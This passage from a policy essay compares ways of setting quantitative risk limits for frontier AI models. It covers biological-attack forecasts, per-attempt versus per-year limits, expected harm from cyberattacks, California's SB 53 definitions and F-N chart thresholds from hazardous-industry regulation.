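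The subjectivity of these estimates matters more when the limit is close to them. If the limit were 0.1% a year, the 2023 researchers' median answer for the next 100 years, which converts to 0.05% a year, would be below it, while their mean answer, which converts to 0.16%, would be above it. A verdict that depends on the choice of average is not much use. With Russell's limit, even if the median were 1,000 times too high, the corrected figure would still exceed the limit by a factor of 50. Only an error as large as the one in Karger's study would bring it within the limit. Grace and colleagues doubt that their own respondents were that suggestible, since researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers.

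The AI Futures Project accepts a more practical version of the objection. It calls risk assessment subjective and warns that a regulator could use it to punish a company it dislikes, because nobody could prove that the assessor's judgement was biased. This is a reason to be careful about who makes the estimates and how they make them.

Abaluck wants to test forecasters on events that happen often enough to check, such as model release dates, scores on future benchmarks and security incidents short of disaster. These tests would show whether events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen about one time in ten, which is the kind of skill needed to apply a trigger of 10% a year. They would not show whether the forecaster can tell a risk of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100 million. Checking that directly would take tens of thousands of forecasts about events that almost never happen.

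## Biological attacks and the chance that anyone tries

Nobody can check a forecast of 1 in 10,000 a year against experience, but analysts can split a yearly risk into parts and look for evidence on each. For biological attacks, the simplest split is:

expected attacks per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds

An attempt is a serious effort to cause mass deaths with a pathogen. Its chance of success depends partly on how much help the attacker gets from an AI model. When the expected number of attacks in a year is well below one, it nearly equals the chance of at least one attack that year.

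A limit can apply to either the chance that an attempt succeeds or the expected number of attacks. The table uses invented numbers to show how a model can meet one limit and break the other. Model A is a specialist tool for a few thousand biologists whose identities the company has checked. Model B is a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 0.005 | 0.1 |
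| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 2% |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0005 | 0.002 |
| Limit of 5% per attempt | Fails | Passes |
| Limit of 1 in 1,000 per year | Passes | Fails |

Attackers who use A are five times as likely to succeed as those who use B, but B leads to four times as many successful attacks because 20 times as many people try. If the company opened A to the public and attempts rose to 0.05 a year, A would exceed both limits even if its capabilities stayed the same.

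### The 2025 forecasting study

The most widely used estimates of the yearly risk come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 knew both laboratory biology and biosecurity.

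Participants estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They estimated it again assuming that AI models had reached one of 13 levels of ability by early 2026. One of these levels was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
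| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| Models match the best virology team on the test | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both safeguards below | 0.4% |

The generalists' answers were similar. The last row assumes that companies keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and defend against jailbreaks. It also assumes that major economies require sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders. A company can put only the model safeguards in place, so it can't claim the whole drop. The drop starts from 1.25%, not 1.5%.

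Most participants thought models would not match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' low baseline depended partly on this mistake. If a forecaster gives a 1.5% risk if models have the capability and a 0.3% risk overall, the chance they assign to the capability can't be higher than 20%, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. This holds for one person's answers but only roughly for medians. Someone who still believed the 1.5% figure after hearing the test result should have raised their overall estimate towards it.

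A later survey suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates after o3 matched the virologists on a written test. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The institute began this work after the o3 result, yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the event was slightly broader and also counted $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not necessarily the same people as in the earlier survey, and some may not have known about the test result. They may also have thought that doing well on a written test makes less difference than the earlier answers implied.

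The middle half of the 77 individual estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. A limit of 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) a year would fall inside that range, so it would be easy to find a qualified forecaster whose estimate is above it and another whose estimate is below it.

The follow-up also tested how forecasters react to evidence. Active Site, a nonprofit, had given 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Among novices with only the internet, 6.6% completed all three, compared with 5.2% of those who also had mid-2025 AI models. The difference was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 12% for the internet-only group and 27% for the group with AI.

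When 65 of the forecasters saw the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and their median estimate rose to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded with AI, it was 1.3%. A tenfold rise in laboratory success therefore raised the estimated risk only about fourfold. That makes sense if laboratory skill is one obstacle among several and if some epidemics would start without help from AI.

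### How many people would try

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025), of the Centre for the Governance of AI, calculates a yearly figure for a scenario that covers only individuals or very small groups who release an engineered virus. Righetti estimates how many people have the skills, how many of them the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die if it did.

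Righetti then supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps people plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

The number of people who could engineer a virus rises much faster, from 89,000 to 981,000. Most of the newcomers are graduates and members of the public, whom Righetti considers much less likely to try than biologists with doctorates. In the scenario with AI help, the yearly rate is 0.3 in a million for the biologists and 0.06 in a million for the graduates.

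These rates depend partly on AI's abilities. Righetti assumes that AI help doubles the rate, from 0.03 to 0.06 in a million for graduates and from 0.01 to 0.02 in a million for the public. Without this doubling, the final risk would be about 0.6% instead of 1.0%. So a large part of the estimated increase depends on how people would behave, which no biology test can measure.

Righetti gives a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, which implies that somebody with the necessary skills attempts an attack about once every 130 years at the baseline and once every 20 years with AI help. There is little evidence for such rates, and the 90% range for the yearly risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to about 13%.

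### A limit of 25 percentage points

A limit can assume that someone attempts an attack, which avoids having to estimate how many people would try. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a limit for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. It would class a model as an intolerable risk if the model added at least 25 percentage points to an attempted attack's chance of success.

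The proposal includes two alternative limits for tests that don't produce a probability of success. The first is a 25-point rise in the accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, as scored by experts. The second is reached when a model takes beginners at least halfway to expert performance and the gain is at least 10 points. These limits are below the level the proposal treats as severe, to leave a margin of safety.

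Percentage points are a sensible unit because, if the number of attempts stays the same, the number of extra attacks equals the number of attempts times the rise in points.

But 25 points is a large allowance unless almost nobody tries. If a model adds 25 points to an attempt's chance of success, keeping extra attacks below 1 in 10,000 a year requires no more than one attempt every 2,500 years. Parry and colleagues' hypothetical trial involved a gain of 20 points in success at laboratory tasks, from 5% to 25%. That differs from success at an attack, but if a regulator applied the 25-point limit to the trial, the model would pass, even though forecasters thought the yearly risk would more than double.

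Raman and colleagues also apply the limit to each stage of an attack separately, which lets small gains accumulate. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each of three stages, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. A model that adds 24 points to each stage stays within the limit every time, but raises the overall chance to about 40.5%, a gain of 28 points.

They acknowledge that a model's dangerous knowledge might be tolerable if the chance of anyone using a weapon were close to zero. Because they lack reliable estimates of that chance, they prefer a cautious limit on the model's abilities. This reasoning supports leaving the chance of an attempt out of the test, but it does not show whether 25 points is cautious enough.

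### The expected harm from one deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, write one for a hypothetical AI assistant and include the number of attempts. Their limit is on expected harm per year, in whatever unit the company chooses, such as deaths or dollars. They calculate:

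extra harm per year = *a* × *D* × (*P* with the assistant − *P* without it)

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts per year, *D* is the average harm from a successful attempt, and *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, averaged over attackers who give up after different lengths of time.

Suppose someone attempts a biological attack every five years, and a successful attack kills a million people on average. Without help from an AI assistant, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, so the expected toll is 200 deaths a year. If an assistant without safeguards raised the chance to 0.5%, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, an increase of 800. If safeguards held the chance to 0.2%, the toll would be 400, an increase of 200. A company with a limit of 500 extra expected deaths a year would therefore need the safeguards. If there were one attempt every year, the same safeguarded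 assistant would add 1,000 expected deaths a year and exceed the limit.

Clymer and colleagues measure safeguards by how long they delay an attacker. A red team, a group that tries to defeat a system's defences, works through a set of harmful requests while the company records how long each success takes. The company then adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. If getting past the safeguards takes six weeks of a 26-week effort, the attacker has the same chance of success as somebody who spent 20 weeks with an unprotected model. Some attackers would give up before getting past the safeguards.

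The company repeats the tests after release because people may find and share new jailbreaks. In one simulation, a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards takes three months to push the yearly risk above the limit, because attackers still need time to use the model's help. A company that reacts within a month would stay below the limit. This approach works only for slow attacks, and Clymer and colleagues leave faster ones as an open problem.

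They assume that the number of attempts per year is fixed and would stay the same even if a powerful jailbreak were released. They admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a company can choose cautious values. For attempts, that means picking a number high enough to include people who would try only if it were easier.

Their definition of an attempt makes this harder. It requires a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Someone who would once have given up after a week, but continues past two weeks because the assistant is helpful, adds an attempt that a count from before the assistant existed would miss.

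### What the forecast takes as given

These estimates have different conditions attached, and it is easy to mix them up. Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, so that nobody can argue afterwards about whether the event happened. The template behind his GPT-7 example has five parts:

- the condition under which the forecast applies
- the outcome, including how severe it must be
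- the deadline
- the place and the population
- the causal role of the model

The table compares the estimates on all of these except the place.

| Source | Condition | Outcome | Period | Model's causal role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raman and colleagues | Somebody attempts an attack | The attempt succeeds | None | Adds at least 25 points to the chance of success |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Models reach a given ability | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 2028 | None required |
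| Righetti | Models teach laboratory skills and help plan attacks | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | One year | None required |
| Clymer and colleagues | A company deploys an assistant | Expected harm | One year | Difference from a world without the assistant |
| Abaluck | A company deploys a model without enhanced safeguards | At least a million deaths | By a set date | But-for cause or substantial factor |

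A risk estimate conditional on a capability accounts for how many attempts people make, which an estimate conditional on an attempt does not, but it doesn't assign the risk to anyone. Once o3 matched the virologists, the condition was met for the whole world, including companies whose models were much weaker. Nothing in the forecast shows how to divide the increase of 1.2 percentage points, from 0.3% to 1.5%, among developers.

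The forecasting study also counts epidemics in which AI plays no role. Parry and colleagues specify that "human-caused" includes accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. Raman and colleagues cite the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's estimate that laboratory accidents could cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years, or about 0.01% to 0.2% a year, though critics strongly disputed its assumptions. If the high end were right, accidents could account for more than half of the 0.3% baseline. A company that compared its own limit with 0.3% would be measuring its model's risk against a total that includes those accidents.

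A forecast of the risk if a company deploys a model comes closest to the decision the company actually makes. But the deployment doesn't necessarily cause all of that risk. A company might release a model without safeguards because regulation is weak, and weak regulation would also make other companies' models more dangerous. The forecast would include both effects. Abaluck accepts that comparing the risk under different policies would be more useful for decisions, but he thinks the answers would depend heavily on the details of each policy. He therefore uses conditional forecasts, which can indicate that somebody should act but not what they should do. Clymer and colleagues do subtract a baseline, though which baseline a company should choose is disputed.

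### Cox's objection and the replies

Counterterrorism analysts multiplied similar factors long before anyone applied the method to AI. The US Department of Homeland Security used the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to decide which infrastructure to protect. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability is the chance that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) objected that the formula ignores correlations among its terms. He also argued that assigning a probability to an intelligent enemy's actions can give ambiguous or mistaken results, because the enemy adapts. He preferred to model the attacker's best response to each possible defence and choose a defence on that basis.

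The correlation problem applies to AI because whatever makes an attack easier may also attract more attackers. Suppose a model's safeguards have a 50% chance of holding for the year and a 50% chance of failing because somebody publishes a way round them. If they hold, the expected number of attempts is 0.1, each with a 1% chance of success. If they fail, the expected number is one, with a 10% chance of success. The averages are 0.55 attempts and a 5.5% chance of success, and multiplying them gives about 0.03 successful attacks. Multiplying within each case before averaging gives the correct figure, about 0.05.

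Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the probabilistic approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". They also saw no fundamental difference between conditioning a probability on current knowledge for terrorism and for natural hazards or engineered systems.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. An attacker who learns which attacks the defenders consider most likely can pick a different one, which makes the assessment wrong. Brown and Cox also showed that the chance of success "given an attack" is ambiguous unless analysts know how the attacker decides when to act. Attackers who wait for a good opportunity succeed more often but strike later.

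Ezell answered in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and complained that toy examples prove little about real risk analysis. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take account of something the terrorists know and they don't, and that one small counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They also pointed to an evaluation of a US military system for predicting conflict. A crude model that relied heavily on past events could come close to the system's accuracy targets, but it would miss every new conflict. Similarly, someone who forecast no biological attack every year would have an excellent record but no ability to give warning.

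Much of this argument is about which targets to defend. An attacker who switches targets can make a ranking of targets wrong without changing the total risk much, and a risk limit needs only the total. The point about patience is more serious for AI. If some people will act only once they have a 50% chance of success, they will make no attempts until a model is good enough to give them that chance. Few past attempts might therefore mean that few people want to attack, or that many are waiting. When those who are waiting do act, they will succeed more often than the novices a company recruits for a trial.

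Better information could also discourage some attackers. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker chooses between two plans with a 30% and a 60% chance of working. If research could reveal in advance whether each plan would work, there would be a 28% chance of learning that neither would, and the attacker would then have no reason to try. Accurate answers from an AI model might have the same effect by showing people that their plans would fail, though no company should count on it.

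### Limiting success or limiting attacks

The main argument for limiting the chance of success is that developers can measure it. A company can compare volunteers who have its model with volunteers who don't, but it can't run a trial to find out how many people want to start an epidemic, and the security services that know most about this have reasons not to publish it. If the limit applied to attacks per year, a company with a bad test result could argue that hardly anybody would try, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. Under such a limit, cutting the estimated number of attempts by a factor of ten would let the chance of success rise by the same factor.

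A limit on success also avoids treating attempts as fixed, when they depend partly on how easy success looks. In Righetti's model, AI help that makes more people able to attack also makes each graduate twice as likely to try.

But a limit on an attempt's chance of success allows a model to give the same help to a billion people as to a thousand, as in the example of the invented models A and B. Under such a limit, a company gets little credit for identity checks or reports to the police, though these may deter people from trying. The limit also leaves out how many attacks to expect, so nobody can add it to other risks or compare it with what society accepts elsewhere.

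A regulator could ask each company to estimate only the measurable part of the risk, which is how much its model increases an attack's chance of success. A government body with access to intelligence would publish a cautious assumption about the number of attempts and raise it as the chance of success rises. Companies could then no longer lower their risk estimates by assuming fewer attempts, though the official number might still be badly wrong.

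The resulting limits would be much stricter than 25 points. To keep the added chance of a successful attack below 1 in 10,000 a year, a model could raise an attempt's chance of success by at most one percentage point if there were one attempt per century, or a tenth of a point if there were one per decade. Trials of the present size can't detect increases that small. If laboratory skill were the only obstacle, reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 6% would take about 16,000 volunteers, roughly 100 times as many as Active Site had. If other obstacles stopped four out of five people who had the skill, the one-point limit would allow a five-point rise in the laboratory, which a trial could detect with about 900 volunteers.

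## Expected deaths or the chance of a disaster above a set size

A limit on the number of successful biological attacks per year treats an attack that kills 60 people the same as one that kills 60 million. Regulators can account for the death toll in two common ways, by limiting expected harm or by limiting the exceedance probability, which is the chance of harm above a stated size.

The two measures can give different results for the same activities. Suppose one activity is certain to cause an accident each year that kills 100 people. Another has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and otherwise harms nobody.

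| | Certain 100 deaths | 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths | 100% | 0.01% |
| Chance of more than 1,000 deaths | 0% | 0.01% |

A limit of 1% a year on the chance of an accident that kills more than 50 people would ban the first activity and allow the second, while a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance of one that kills more than 1,000 would do the reverse. A limit on expected deaths would either allow both or ban both.

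### The harmonized thresholds of July 2026

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to base common AI thresholds on expected harm. It calls for a shared minimum, measured the same way at every company, because the companies' own thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare. It covers cyberattacks, biological attacks and automated AI research, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI.

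For the two kinds of attack, they start from a formula much like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. They apply the formula to each kind of attack with and without AI, and add up the differences. The result covers one model for one year and depends on how the company releases the model. They assume that publishing a model's weights for anyone to download doubles the harm compared with ordinary public access, and that keeping the model inside the company removes nearly all of the harm.

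Their worked example, on cyberattacks, starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this total among ten kinds of attack, then estimate what a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, would add. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, 20% more with it, a 12% chance that each extra attempt succeeds, and a loss of $10,000 per success. The extra losses come to $19.2 billion a year.

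The table shows five of the ten kinds of attack. The numbers of successful attacks follow from their assumptions.

| Kind of attack | Extra successes per year | Average loss | Extra expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 1.9 million | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3,000 | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Attacks through a software supplier | 0.35 | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
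| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 0.0024 | $3 billion | $0.007 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 0.00024 | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |
| All ten kinds | 2.4 million | | $67.9 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare the total with a reference level of $1 billion a year. To get below it, a company would have to cut criminals' effective access to the model to about 1.5% of what they would have if it were public. They estimate that offering the model only to vetted customers would reduce the harm to $0.32 billion, but their figures for how well vetting works are guesses.

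They acknowledge the other weaknesses. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion, so the split is not independent evidence. They ignore the ways AI helps defenders, although $18 billion would remain even if defenders cancelled out all the low-skill attacks. They also have two estimates of the chance that an intrusion into a large company's network succeeds, 60% and 8.4%, and can't explain the difference. The table uses 60%, and with 8.4% the total would fall to about $52 billion, still far above the reference level.

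Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold based on a simulated attack on a corporate network, rather than on dollars. A model crosses it if it completes the 32-step attack from start to finish in at least some of a set of attempts, within a fixed computing budget. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, while earlier models never did. Anterola and colleagues argue that this jump from zero would justify the threshold even if their dollar figures were wrong.

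They require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to be above zero, which is meant to stop one lucky run from deciding the matter. It doesn't, because the bound they chose, Clopper–Pearson, is above zero whenever there is at least one success.

For biological attacks, they measure harm in casualties and propose no number. There have been almost no sophisticated attacks, so nobody can check estimates of *N*, *P* or *h* against experience. The available tests either cover only part of the path from planning an attack to carrying it out, or come from a single company whose results outsiders can't reproduce.

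They do describe a possible threshold for use once experts supply the missing estimates. A model would cross it by multiplying an attempt's chance of success by a set factor, such as two, at the 90th percentile of simulated results. The gains would have to come at the hardest stages, such as acquiring materials and delivering the agent. But this ratio leaves out the number of attempts and the death toll. It also treats doubling a 0.01% chance of success the same as doubling a 10% chance, although the second raises the chance by 1,000 times as much.

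Automated AI research has no harm figure either, because Anterola and colleagues don't think anyone can model the harm from something so new. Their threshold is AI progress of at least five times the past trend for at least three months, measured with an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's score on the index rose 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 44 points a year. The past trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times the trend and Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold.

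The figure comes from the companies' own policies. OpenAI's policy refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, and Anthropic's refers to double the normal rate over a year. If "several months" means three, both give 12 extra months of progress, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 and (2 − 1) × 12 = 12. The two standards still differ for slower, longer accelerations. A company that sustained 2.7 times the trend rate would gain about 20 extra months of progress every year without ever crossing OpenAI's fivefold threshold. The measure also detects an acceleration only after it has happened, and it can't show whether AI caused it.

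So expected harm guides the reasoning in this proposal, but it doesn't decide whether a model has crossed any of the three thresholds.

### Definitions that name a size of harm

Lawmakers have mostly taken the other approach and named a size. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, covers "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

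- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

An earlier draft set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

SB 53 doesn't attach a probability to "foreseeable and material," which could describe a 1 in 100 chance or a 1 in 100,000 chance. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework with thresholds they choose and then follow it, but it doesn't cap the risk.

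New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, according to Anterola and colleagues, whose description includes no probability. In a June policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended a definition in line with California's. It suggested that a government agency could act against models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", but gave no number for that risk.

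OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, described in the first section, is much higher, at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars, and also has no probability attached. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would not meet OpenAI's threshold.

The definitions also imply different exchange rates between people and money. California's threshold works out to $20 million per person killed or seriously injured. If we read OpenAI's as 2,000 people or $200 billion, it works out to $100 million per person. Neither source presents its two figures as equivalent, but anyone adding deaths and damage into one total has to choose a rate.

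### What "single incident" leaves out

California's threshold applies to single incidents, so it excludes harm that accumulates over many. If a model helped criminals carry out 1,000 separate thefts of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. If a model contributed to one accident a week that killed 50 people, the deaths would total 2,600 a year, but no accident would exceed the threshold.

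What counts as one incident also matters, and the law's definitions don't explain it. A virus that spreads around the world from one release is presumably a single incident. A malicious software update that reaches 10,000 companies could be one incident or 10,000.

The cyber estimate above shows how much the two measures can differ. If every successful attack cost exactly the average for its kind, only the last two kinds in the table would exceed $1 billion. The model would add about 0.0026 such incidents a year, which is about a 0.3% annual chance of contributing to one, even though its expected harm is 68 times the $1 billion reference. But this result is sensitive to how much costs vary. If one in ten of the attacks through software suppliers cost more than $1 billion, the chance would be nearly 4%.

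Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their annual total and California's threshold for a single incident are different quantities. They use $1 billion only as a rough reference, and say that most of their total comes from small attacks that never approach a catastrophe. Even the larger attacks might not count under California's law, which covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal gang closely directed the model would fall outside that part of the definition.

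### How rare disasters dominate an expected value

In the cyber example, common small losses make up nearly all the expected harm. For risks such as pandemics, most of the expected harm may come from rare, large disasters. The next table uses invented probabilities for four sizes of disaster.

| Deaths | Chance per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
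| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Any of these | About 1 in 90 | 1,111 |

The largest disaster accounts for 90% of the expected deaths, though it would happen only once in 100,000 years on average. Its probability is also the hardest to estimate. If the true probability were 1 in 10,000, the total would rise from 1,111 expected deaths to 10,111. If it were 1 in a million, the total would fall to 211. The chance of a disaster that kills more than 50 people would stay at about 1.1% in every case.

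This makes a fixed line easier to work with, because analysts can estimate the chance of crossing it from smaller and more frequent events, but it is also the fixed line's main weakness. Suppose two models each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a disaster, with the first killing 51 people and the second 5 million. Their expected deaths are about 0.005 and 500 a year, yet both count the same against a line at 50 deaths. A company that reduced the second disaster's toll from 5 million to 51 would be no closer to meeting the limit.

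Expected deaths per year equal the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, plus the frequency of those that kill at least two, plus the frequency of those that kill at least three, and so on. An accident that kills three people is counted in the first three terms, once for each death. A limit on the frequency of accidents at or above a set size directly restricts only one of these terms. Larger accidents can't be more frequent than that limit, but they can kill any number of people.

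Suppose a company must keep the chance of an accident with more than 50 deaths below 1 in 10,000 a year. It could meet this limit even if every such accident would kill all 8 billion people alive, which would mean nearly 800,000 expected deaths a year.

If the limit is instead 100 expected deaths a year, a disaster that kills at least a million people can have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and extinction at most 1 in 80 million, because anything higher would exceed the limit on its own. But the company could kill 100 people every year and comply. A limit on expected deaths is therefore stricter about huge disasters, and more lenient about small ones, than a limit on the chance of a disaster above 50 deaths.

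### Limits at several sizes

Regulators can avoid choosing between these weaknesses by limiting the chance of harm at several sizes at once, usually with a line on an F-N chart. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues reported a range from one in a million a year to one in 100 billion. That range comes from *Evaluation of Risk Acceptance Criteria for Transporting Hazardous Materials* (2020), a survey that Sandia National Laboratories carried out for the US Federal Railroad Administration.

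Most of the limits are formulas in which *N* is the number of deaths. For example, Britain treats the transport of dangerous goods as unacceptable if accidents that kill *N* or more people happen more often than 0.1/*N* times a year. The table gives the results for 1,000 deaths. Some regulators, such as British nuclear regulators, set two lines.

| Limit | Unacceptable above | Acceptable below | Falls with |
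|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, transport of dangerous goods | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | *N* |
| US standard for liquefied gas sites | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | *N* |
| Belgium, fixed sites | 1 in 100 million | None given | *N*² |
| Netherlands, fixed sites | 1 in a billion | None given | *N*² |
| Switzerland, fixed sites and road tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion | *N*² |

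The formula for Britain's lower line gives one in 10 million, not the one in a million that Koessler and colleagues report. On these figures, acceptable risk still varies by a factor of 10,000.

Part of that variation comes from the reference unit. The Swiss limit applies to each 100 metres of road tunnel, so a 10-kilometre tunnel has 100 sections, each with its own full limit. Other authorities set limits per kilometre of route, per ship, or for all the transport near a community. The Federal Railroad Administration survey recommends one limit for the whole route, because a limit per kilometre could let a long route pass and a short one fail even if both were expected to kill the same number of people.

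The last column shows how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the death toll rises. If the limit is proportional to 1/*N*, every tenfold range of sizes, such as 10 to 100 deaths, can contribute the same number of expected deaths. Risk analysts usually call this a neutral limit. If the limit is proportional to 1/*N*², like the Dutch nuclear limit in the first section, each tenfold range can contribute only a tenth as many expected deaths as the one below it.

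Some places go further and set a ceiling on deaths. Hong Kong doesn't accept any accident that could kill more than 1,000 people, however unlikely, and Belgium has a similar rule. According to the survey, it may be impossible to prove that a frequency is exactly zero. Applied literally to AI, a ceiling like this would rule out any model with any chance of contributing to a pandemic.

### The case for extra aversion to large disasters

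Supporters of a steeper limit can point to how people react to accidents. According to the Federal Railroad Administration survey, people consider one road accident with ten deaths worse than ten accidents with one death each. A limit that doesn't reflect this may not last long after the first major disaster.

A better argument is that large disasters do damage beyond the immediate deaths. An epidemic that fills the hospitals also kills people who have heart attacks and can't get treatment. If enough people die, there may be too few left to run the water supply or bring in the harvest. Large disasters are also harder to reverse. Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin of safety for more consequential and irreversible harms.

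The main argument against extra aversion to large accidents is that it can lead to more deaths. Suppose a regulator uses the exponent of 1.2 that the NRC's advisers proposed in 1980 to choose between two designs. The first has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and the second kills three people a year in separate accidents. The first causes one expected death a year, but its weighted score is about 4 and the second's is 3, so the regulator would choose the second, which kills three times as many people on average.

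If a million people are equally exposed, each has a 1 in a million chance of dying each year under the first design and a 3 in a million chance under the second. Any one of them would have reason to object to choosing the second.

Part of this disagreement disappears if analysts count all the deaths. If an epidemic's indirect effects would double its toll, analysts should use the doubled figure, and then they don't need a special weight for those effects. Public reaction and irreversibility remain, and regulators can decide openly how much those matter. Using an exponent hides that decision, because few people could say whether 1.2 or 2 better matches their values.

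Exponents also give odd results at the scale of AI's worst cases. Extending Britain's upper line for dangerous goods to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 80 billion a year, which is 800 times stricter than the 1 in 100 million that Stuart Russell proposed for extinction by AI. Britain's line is the most lenient in the table. The Swiss and Dutch lines would give about 1 in 60 sextillion (a 6 followed by 22 zeros). Nobody designed these limits for disasters of this size. The Swiss line for acceptable risk stops at 1,000 deaths, and the one for unacceptable risk stops at 10,000.

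### Whether expected deaths captures extinction

Measuring risk in expected deaths gives extinction a large weight. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction equals 800,000 expected deaths. Anyone who considers that chance acceptable for a new model has to explain what benefit would justify that many expected deaths.

If a company believed that its model would save a million lives through faster medical research, a calculation based only on net expected deaths could favour release despite a small chance that the model would kill everyone. Most people would probably want a say before a company took that risk for benefits it had estimated itself. A limit that counts only harms can prevent the company from using those benefits to offset the risk.

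Expected deaths also leave out the future generations that extinction would prevent. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would cause 7.92 billion deaths, and extinction would cause 8 billion, only 1% more. But survivors of the first disaster could rebuild, so people who care about future generations consider extinction much more than 1% worse.

If the calculation includes future people, the answer depends almost entirely on how many there would be. If extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives, a 1 in 10,000 chance of it means an expected loss of about 11 million lives, present and future. If it would prevent 10 trillion, the expected loss is about a billion. Some people would also object to counting future people at all, on the grounds that someone who never exists can't be a victim. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the hard moral judgements that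 anyone setting a threshold has to make.

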